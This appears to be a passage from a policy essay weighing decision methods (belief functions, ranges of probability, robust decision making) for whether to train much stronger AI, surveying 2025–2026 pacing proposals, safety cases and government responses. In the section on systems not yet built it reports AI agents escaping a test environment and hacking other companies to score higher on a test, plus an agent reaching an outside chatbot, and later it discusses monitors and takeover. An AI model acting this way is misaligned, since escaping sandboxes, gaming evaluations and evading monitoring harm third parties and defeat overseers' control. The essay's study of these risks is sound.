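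Pearl interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a claim. An engineer repairing a circuit usually wants to know which component is probably faulty, and would waste time waiting for proof. Similarly, an AI catastrophe could be likely even if nobody could prove it was coming.

In Pearl's example of how Belief can mislead, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is. But his Belief in winning is zero because, while the filling is unknown, neither result of the toss would prove that he had won. Learning the filling would raise his Belief to 50%, whether it was ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay to learn the filling, though neither answer would improve his chances. A laboratory guided by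 Belief could waste money on safety tests in the same way.

A second example undermines the use of the gap between Belief and Plausibility as a measure of ignorance. One of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The jailer names the second prisoner as innocent. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty now depends on how the jailer chooses whom to name when the other two are both innocent. Nobody knows how he chooses, so the probability could be anything from zero to one half. Dempster's rule sets the Belief and Plausibility that the first prisoner is guilty both to exactly one half, so the gap is zero even though the jailer's method is still unknown.

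This is a serious problem for Lohn, who recommends the method because it shows ignorance. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, reports that everyone who replied to his paper acknowledged problems with using belief functions to guide decisions. Shafer (1992), one of them, defended the approach with the example of a partly reliable witness. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a man, the accusation is evidence of his guilt, but the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence of his innocence. The method works well here because the court knows something about the witness's reliability, but nobody has a comparable record of anyone's reliability about AI catastrophe.

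### Ranges of probability

An expert can also give a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a person's mind to a committee. Each member holds one precise probability that fits the evidence, and the committee as a whole represents what the person thinks.

Suppose that the laboratory accepts every *p* from 0.1% to 25%. The expected values at the two ends are:

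| | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | +9.0 | −242.5 |
| Wait a year | +5.6 | −95.5 |

The range straddles the break-even point, so the committee is split. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for such cases:

- **Worst expected value (Γ-maximin)**: choose the option whose lowest expected value in the range is highest. The laboratory should wait, because −95.5 is better than −242.5.
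- **Best expected value (Γ-maximax)**: choose the option whose highest expected value is highest. The laboratory should train now.
- **Maximality**: reject an option only if the whole committee prefers the same alternative to it. Both options are allowed.
- **E-admissibility**: allow an option if at least one committee member thinks it is the best. Both are allowed again.

Choosing by the worst expected value is a compromise between two rules the laboratory has already tried. It becomes ordinary expected value if the range of probabilities shrinks to one number, and maximin if the range stretches from 0% to 100%. Unlike maximin, it can favour training now, if the whole range is below 0.66%. But in this table only the top of the range matters, so adding or removing one alarmed forecaster can change the committee's decision.

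The worst-expected-value rule can also be so cautious that it picks an option no committee member would choose. In an example from Troffaes, a coin has a chance of heads between 28% and 70%, and a gambler can choose among six bets. The rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 however the coin lands. At every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected value, so E-admissibility rules out the safe bet, although maximality allows it.

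The permissive rules have the opposite fault, because they can allow foolish choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Someone who accepts both gains 5 for certain. But either bet alone could have a negative expected value, so a permissive rule lets her refuse both. Elga concluded that people should have precise probabilities, but later acknowledged that some rules for ranges forbid refusing both.

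Evidence can change a range. Suppose that a controllable system always passes a safety test and an uncontrollable one passes 10% of the time. After one pass, the laboratory's range falls from 0.1%–25% to about 0.01%–3.2%, which still includes the break-even point. After a second pass, if the two tests are independent, the top of the range falls to about 0.33%, and the whole committee favours training now. But if the range had started at 0% to 100%, no number of passes would change it, because some members began certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. A laboratory that expects to learn from evidence must therefore exclude some probabilities at the start, and people can dispute the ends of its range much as they would a single estimate.

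The philosopher Seamus Bradley defended imprecise probabilities against several objections in his doctoral thesis, but his conclusions about using them for climate decisions were largely negative. That isn't encouraging for AI risk, where there is far less data than in climate science.

### Robust decision making

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method developed at the research institute RAND. Analysts usually estimate the most likely future and look for the best policy for it. In robust decision making, they start with a proposed policy and search for futures in which it fails. A computer runs a model thousands or even millions of times with different assumptions and identifies what the failures have in common. The analysts then revise the policy to deal with those failures and test it again. Lempert gives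 the example of a 2016 transport plan for the Sacramento region of California, which was meant to improve mobility while cutting greenhouse gases. The method exposed conditions that threatened the plan.

A small version for the laboratory has six futures, which combine three possible chances of an uncontrollable system (0.1%, 1% and 10%) with two possible results of the year of preparation. The preparation either cuts the loss to 400, as in the decision table, or leaves it at 1,000. The table gives the better option in each future and its lead in expected value.

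| Chance of an uncontrollable system | Preparation cuts the loss | Preparation achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Train now, by 3.4 | Train now, by 4.0 |
| 1% | Wait, by 2.0 | Train now, by 4.0 |
| 10% | Wait, by 56.4 | Train now, by 3.6 |

Training now is better in four of the six futures, but by at most 4 units, while waiting can be better by 56 units. Waiting is therefore the more robust choice. In the table, when the danger is 1% or more, waiting is worse only if the preparation achieves nothing, so the laboratory could wait but review its safety research after three months for signs that the preparation is not working. Planners call such a warning sign a signpost. If the list included a future in which a careless rival builds first, waiting could be 800 units behind, and the laboratory would need another option, such as an agreement with the rival.

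Nobody seems to have applied the full method to AI policy yet. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an article on the forum LessWrong, proposed doing so. A later post there, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, proposes that think tanks test their plans against tens of thousands of simulated futures, including different ways China might blockade or invade Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chipmaking takes place. Its author knew of no one doing such testing for AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses related ideas to recommend that regulators be able to act early and adjust quickly as conditions change, but it offers general principles and does not test particular policies.

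The later proposal also warns that secrecy in companies and governments may hide a signpost until it is too late to prepare, and that several think tanks adapting the same model may all fail in the same way. A larger difficulty is that nobody has observed a loss of control over advanced AI, so models of it can't be checked against real events as Sacramento's planners could check theirs against real traffic. If a model leaves out how control would fail, running it more times doesn't correct the omission.

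### Objections from science and technology studies

These methods largely answer the complaint that risk analysts hide their uncertainty behind one authoritative number. Stirling's grid already recommends scenarios and sensitivity tests when there is little basis for assigning probabilities. A minister who sees the range from 0.1% to 25% can tell that the experts haven't settled the matter, which she couldn't tell from a single average.

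Robust decision making also leaves room for public participation. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that predictions can undermine trust when surprises are certain. Lempert wants experts to use several models and to develop solutions with the people affected, a process he calls "deliberation with analysis". This is close to what Jasanoff asked for, and participants can score policies on separate goals without combining the scores into one total. Triplets and ranges leave less room for participation because they describe doubt about *p*, while someone else has already decided what the outcomes are worth and whose losses count.

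None of the methods solves the problem of outcomes that nobody has listed. Lohn's player can say that she is ignorant of exactly half the die because she knows it has six sides, but an expert who reports 0.5 for ignorance about AI has no known total of outcomes to take half of. Dominitz and Manski note that methods using several probability distributions still apply them to the same fixed list of states. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes a similar objection for the most advanced AI, where "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated". It proposes systematically devising catastrophe scenarios, then estimating a probability and a loss for each one. This would make the list longer, but nobody could tell when it was complete.

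The numbers can also be quoted selectively. From the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], a company could truthfully announce that the Belief in catastrophe is only 0.1%, and a campaigner that its Plausibility is 99.7%. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. Whether they should depends on how governments ought to respond to ignorance, and the triplet only measures how much ignorance there is.

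## What each approach recommends for a system not yet built

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A strong model can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it, so a decision at release may come too late. The developer has to decide earlier, with no finished model to test, whether to train one much stronger than any tested so far.

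### Four answers to one question

Risk sociologists who follow Beck would have states decide together whether to build the system, rather than let a company decide alone. People abroad who might suffer the consequences would also have a say. The developer would have to explain who gains from the model and who would be held responsible for a disaster. Beck does not specify a default if governments fail to agree, so in practice the developer would probably go ahead.

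Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) would leave more of the decision with the company and its regulator. Before that decision, they would have citizens help determine what the model is for, who is vulnerable to it and which results should stop the work. Experts would also have to defend their assumptions at this stage, though nobody would have to prove the model safe.

Under strong precaution, the developer must show that training the model is safe enough before starting. Expected-value reasoning has no presumption against training, so its users compare training, waiting and abandoning the project on equal terms. It also has no rule for who should make the comparison.

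| | Risk sociology | STS | Strong precaution | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | States together, with a say for everyone exposed | Company and regulator, after public deliberation | A regulator | Not specified |
| **Evidence asked for** | Who gains, who is exposed, who is answerable | Purpose, vulnerable groups, alternatives, a plan for learning | A positive case for safety | Probabilities and values for each option |
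| **Who must prove what** | Developer must justify exposing others | Experts must defend their assumptions | Developer must show safety to an agreed standard | Nobody; the best estimate counts |
| **Default** | None | None without a deadline | Do not train | None; inaction is one of the options |
| **What changes the answer** | Agreement of those exposed | A better alternative, or a newly noticed group or danger | A sufficient safety case, or an equal danger from not training | An estimate that crosses the tie point |

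The approaches differ most when evidence is missing, as it usually is before training. A regulator who follows strong precaution treats a missing safety argument as a reason to refuse permission. An analyst who uses expected value becomes less sure of *p*, but may still recommend training if the benefits are large enough. Few real proposals follow a single approach, because people can take their position on authority from one and their standard of evidence from another.

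### Calls for a ban and calls for brakes

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers included Hinton, his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

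The signers took a strongly precautionary position, making prohibition the default and putting the burden on people who want to build the technology. They gave no probability. They also demanded public consent, so the public could refuse a system even if scientists agreed it was safe. That demand is reasonable when everyone would share the danger, but the signers did not explain how to measure consensus or buy-in. Their statement also leaves the training decision partly open, because nobody can be sure before training whether the next model will be superintelligent. A developer could support the ban and still start the run.

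The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is much milder. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who quote the letter in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of ability appear in a country or the world. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed the letter within a day or so.

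The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow AI development if that became necessary, which is an argument from option value. They did not say that it should slow down now. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joseph Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, explains why this ability matters separately from progress in making AI safe and skill at evaluating its risks. A company could evaluate a risk correctly and still be unable to stop, because its competitors would carry on.

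Axios compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. A company can safely agree to slow down only if it can check that its rivals are doing the same, and checking requires equipment, inspectors and rules that do not yet exist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it will be too late to put these in place once a slowdown is urgent. This is a good argument at almost any value of *p*, since preparing to slow down requires far less sacrifice than slowing down.

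But the signers could agree partly because they left the hardest questions open. They did not say who would use the tools or what evidence would justify using them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and that favouring the idea is much easier than defending any particular mechanism. He expects governments to attempt pacing soon anyway, perhaps with a flawed mechanism chosen in a hurry.

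### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and better alignment with its developers' intentions. He adds that no incident prompted the delay. By this account, Anthropic acted without waiting for an incident, as supporters of precaution recommend.

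Amodei's general reasoning is not precautionary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks developers and governments can make the risks of AI "very small" by choosing well. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

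He is right that *p* depends on what people do, as Wynne's idea of indeterminacy also implies. In the decision table, however, waiting leaves *p* unchanged. If waiting instead halved *p* but left the loss at 1,000, it would be worth 6 − 503*p*, and the two options would tie at a *p* of about 0.79% instead of 0.66%. The laboratory would still need to estimate the danger, and it would also need to estimate how much its own precautions reduce that danger.

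A developer can believe that safe AI is possible without having good evidence that its next model will be safe. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind, which makes continuing the default. A supporter of strong precaution would instead require that evidence before development continued.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models the future of AI, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during that time.

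The delay may still be useful, because Lifland's figure is about when dangerous systems arrive, while Amodei mainly wanted time to improve security and alignment. The decision table counts each year of delay as a loss of 4 units, so six weeks is a loss of about 0.46 units. The delay would outweigh that loss if it cut *p* by more than about 0.05 percentage points, for example from 3% to just under 2.95%. Whether Anthropic achieved even this small reduction depends on the quality of the work it did in the meantime, which can't be judged from the length of the delay.

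Amodei also proposed that whenever a developer builds a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. The delay targets recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a stronger one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

A short wait applied to every new model can have more effect than one longer pause. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60 to 90 day wait would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and those for the longer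 wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The comparison between policies is probably more reliable than any of the dates.

Another advantage of a fixed waiting period is that officials can enforce it without agreeing on *p*. They would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable, and a developer might release many small improvements to stay below the threshold.

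The rest of Amodei's proposed legislation gives more power to officials. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run or internal use, accept outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. His plan stops short of strong precaution because a company that had met its duties could train unless the government justified a refusal.

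Lifland supports the blocking power, even though he expects contested judgements, because he trusts companies less to weigh the public's interests against their own. His larger disagreement with Amodei is factual. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America was serious, and resume cautiously only if negotiations failed. Both men compare consequences, but Lifland doesn't share Amodei's apparent view that a domestic slowdown can provide enough safety.

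### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company cited the July break-in and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the highest level of concern for cyberattacks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment. OpenAI was accepting a delay to gather information before making a larger commitment. It also estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it was monitoring.

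In September OpenAI began to turn this practice into a rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that operators of nuclear plants and aircraft already write them, and that writing out the argument helps to find its weak points.

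A safety case usually concerns a particular system in a particular setting, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Before a training run, there is no finished model to inspect as an engineer would inspect a reactor before starting it. The developer can offer evidence about smaller models, the barriers around the new one and the developer's own ability to notice problems. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that new abilities appear unpredictably, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation.

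卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes how the company would decide whether to proceed with a training run. A colleague who did not help write the case for the run would look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. If staff failed to respond in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run would pause automatically.

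When each reviewer has a veto, the most worried one decides, much as only the top of the range matters when a laboratory goes by the worst expected value. The veto's usefulness depends on how differently the reviewers think. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one spots it is about 66% if they judge independently, but only 30% if they all rely on the same briefing and miss the same things. All the reviewers with a veto also work for the company that wants the model, so Beck's objection about who defines the risk still applies.

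OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The company says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolating models from the internet and monitoring them.

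An incident on 20 September tested those barriers. An agent working on a search task used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff stopped the run only after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and runs now stop automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

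Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making approval depend on safety cases. He first argues that a rule against dangerous deployments does not address other dangers, such as a foreign state stealing the methods for building a powerful model. He also argues that the rule may take effect too late, and compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

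Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Honest auditors would then have to reject every such model. He expects commercial pressure to make them approve weak arguments instead, which would let companies continue dangerously with official approval. The same written rule could therefore be a ban or a formality, depending on how much evidence the auditors demanded. OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of his first complaint because they cover training as well as release, but they do not solve this problem.

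His preferred near-term measures need less judgement. One would bar companies from using models made in the last six months for AI research, and another would limit the computing power they use for it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion of self-improving AI by about a year. Independent auditors would check how companies used their computers, and the freed capacity could serve customers or safety researchers. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable.

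OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. The company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the threshold should be. This resembles strong precaution above each threshold and ordinary development below it, so much of its effect would depend on where that threshold is set.

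### How officials act on thin evidence

Bengio and a panel of experts wrote the first International AI Safety Report for about thirty governments and several international bodies in January 2025. The report called the problem these officials face an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or find that prevention is no longer possible. The second report, in February 2026, added that early action can entrench measures that do not work.

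The panel described two ways to soften the dilemma. A government can decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which measures, or it can require developers to supply evidence of safety before a release. Both have weaknesses when the model is untrained, since warning signs help only if they appear before the disaster, and the developer may have little relevant evidence to supply. The panel did not say how to weigh an unnecessary wait against a mistaken decision to train. The decision table assigns them losses of 4 and 600 units, but those numbers are invented and a critic would choose others.

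Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most powerful models. The named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies may give their estimates as numbers, as a label such as "moderate", or as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". They must leave a safety margin and go ahead with development, sale or use only if they judge the risks acceptable.

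The Code combines parts of several approaches. Companies consider probability and severity, as an expected-value analyst would, and the drafters also cite the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet fully assess. The Code lets companies describe risks in words instead of percentages, which avoids false precision, but "unlikely" could mean 5% or 0.1%, and these fall on opposite sides of the laboratory's tie point. Companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The European AI Office can question these criteria, but the company that would profit from taking a risk is the first to judge its danger to the public.

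OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match the European Code and a California transparency law. It applies the assessment to models that OpenAI has released, and to some that it uses internally if they might evade oversight. A model still in training could fall outside the assessment, even though the July break-in involved a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI says that its internal rules go further than the law requires.

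The leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports that they also knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that they saw "significant limitations" in existing safety methods.

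The institute was describing a lack of evidence for safety, which is different from evidence that disaster is likely. Under strong precaution, the letter would be enough to refuse permission for a much stronger model. Someone using expected value would raise *p* and widen the range around it, but could not get a figure from the letter. Burnham did not call for a halt. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states his principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He plans to seek an agreement on it, the Manchester Compact, when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

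According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the Compact would call for people to be able to intervene, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks. Burnham had already said in September that governments should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). This is close to Beck's view that states have to manage global dangers together, though most countries, whose citizens would share the danger, have no seat of their own in the G20.

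There are very different ways to comply with a principle that humans must always keep control. A company might satisfy it with an off switch, while a critic might say the switch does little if a model can copy itself elsewhere. The Compact would help settle the training decision only if governments agreed on what evidence of control a developer must have before training starts.

### The case for resilience

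Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that probabilities of extinction can justify restrictions. They propose an alternative with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The three accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the pace of change to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast models improve. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and think resilience, the most neglected, should become central.

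Resilience means being able to withstand a failure and recover from it. A bank can keep offline copies of its records, and a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Such defences protect against many models, including ones that foreign developers or criminals control. They also help if the danger comes from a source nobody predicted, so the position has much in common with Jasanoff's question about vulnerability and Stirling's advice for cases of ignorance.

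This shifts the attention of a developer planning a much stronger model from the training run to the world around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. After the July break-in, Altman used a similar idea to support slower development, telling a podcast that companies might have to pace their work to give society time "to harden" against new abilities.

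Planners have to judge how bad the worst case could be before they can know whether resilience is enough. Suppose better defences halve both losses in the decision table, to 500 for training now and 200 for waiting. The tie point then doubles from 0.66% to about 1.3%, so society can accept a higher risk before it has to wait. But if the losses stand for extinction, backups would not reduce them, because nobody would be left to recover. The recommendation then depends on the kind of judgement about extinction that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy.

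Kapoor and colleagues can answer that extinction would need many separate steps, and that a resilient society would have more chances to interrupt them. If so, resilience reduces the probability of extinction as well as the damage from smaller disasters. This is plausible, but it assumes that an attacker would act slowly enough, or fail often enough, for people to respond. They also expect human institutions to slow AI's effects, which is more likely in hospitals and law firms than with cyberattacks, which can do harm before their victims adapt. Resilience is worth building on almost any view of AI, but it does not remove the need to decide whether to train a model that might overwhelm it.

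### Where the approaches agree

All these approaches support gathering information before making a large commitment. An expected-value analyst wants tests that could change the decision, while a supporter of precaution wants the developer to pay for them. Jasanoff's followers would also involve people with different motives and knowledge. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could satisfy all of them to some extent, because they would see the company's internal evidence without depending on the company for promotion. Anthropic has already begun to work with some outside evaluators. Their value will depend on whether they can publish bad news and whether anyone has to act on it.

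The approaches also favour keeping options open. A developer can run smaller experiments first, as OpenAI did in August, and a government can build the means to verify a slowdown before deciding whether it wants one.

Reporting incidents is the easiest measure to support. Signatories to the European Code must report serious incidents within days, and both Burnham and Amodei want disclosure. The July break-in shows why this helps, because OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring within weeks and other companies could learn from its mistakes. Incident reports can also provide some of the record that forecasts of AI catastrophe lack. But they are better evidence about minor failures than about extinction, and a year with few reports might only mean that the monitors missed something.

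### Where they part

The expected-value approach offers the least guidance on who should have the authority to decide, because a company, a parliament and a world assembly could all multiply the same probabilities by the same losses. But a company that can lose no more than its assets will value the options differently from the public, as the insurance example showed, so the choice of decision-maker can determine the answer. OpenAI's vetoes make it easier for one executive to stop a run, but they do not give the public a vote. Burnham and Beck would move the decision to governments, and the signers of the October statement also wanted the public's agreement. Governments have their own motives, including a military interest in the strongest models, so moving the decision to them does not guarantee more caution.

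People disagree about whether to stop AI development partly because they disagree about whether a pause would be temporary. Katja Grace, who helped found AI Impacts, thinks the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" beside those of too little. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks humanity is unlikely to stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. By contrast, the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would end the rush of investment behind AI, and considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

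With the decision table's numbers, wolajacy's fear of a permanent pause hardly matters, because at a *p* of 3% abandoning AI forever is better than either training now or waiting. But if controllable AI were worth 1,000 units when the laboratory trains now and 996 when it waits, with the losses unchanged, training now would be worth 940 and waiting about 954. Training now would then be better if the pause had more than about a 1.5% chance of becoming permanent. People who expect enormous benefits therefore have good reason to worry about even a small chance of never restarting.

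The evidence that a pause might become permanent is weak. wolajacy accepts that computers would keep getting cheaper during a pause, making it easier to restart development. Investors and governments also lost interest in AI in the 1970s and late 1980s, and research recovered both times. A deliberate ban might last longer than a loss of funding, especially if officials built powerful institutions to enforce it, but this history supports Grace's view on permanence more than wolajacy's. Even a temporary pause, if long, could lead to many deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

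The last disagreement is over whether a probability can justify coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that an extinction forecast can. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid this dispute. The signers of the October statement asked for consensus, Amodei wrote of "unacceptable" risk, and Burnham appealed to human control, but none of them tied the restriction to a numerical probability.

Leaving out the percentage makes agreement easier, but an official who has to block a training run still needs reasons that a court and the developer can examine. A recorded escape from a test environment is a better reason than a p(doom) of 10%, because both sides can inspect the logs and argue about what happened. It could justify compulsory isolation and monitoring, or a halt until the developer repaired the fault. A long ban on all stronger models would also require judging that such repairs will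 not be enough, and no incident so far has settled that.
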